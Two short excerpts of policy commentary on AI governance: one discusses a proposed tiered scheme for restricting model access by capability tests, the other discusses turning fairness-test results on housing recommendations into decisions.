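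*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes using capability tests to decide who may use a model as well as what its developer must do. Anthropic already does something similar by reserving Mythos for approved organisations. Restricting access is less drastic than blocking a release, but it limits people because of a judgment about a model. The rules for choosing who gets access need their own evidence, since a benchmark doesn't measure whether an applicant is trustworthy.

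The network's guidance doesn't explain how to interpret results, the step between a score and a decision. The advice NFHA requested on what to do about harmful results would fill part of this gap. For instance, a housing website could send its model 1,000 pairs of requests, identical except for the buyer's race, and compare the recommendations. Before running the test, it should decide how large a difference would make it withdraw the model and who would have the authority to do so.
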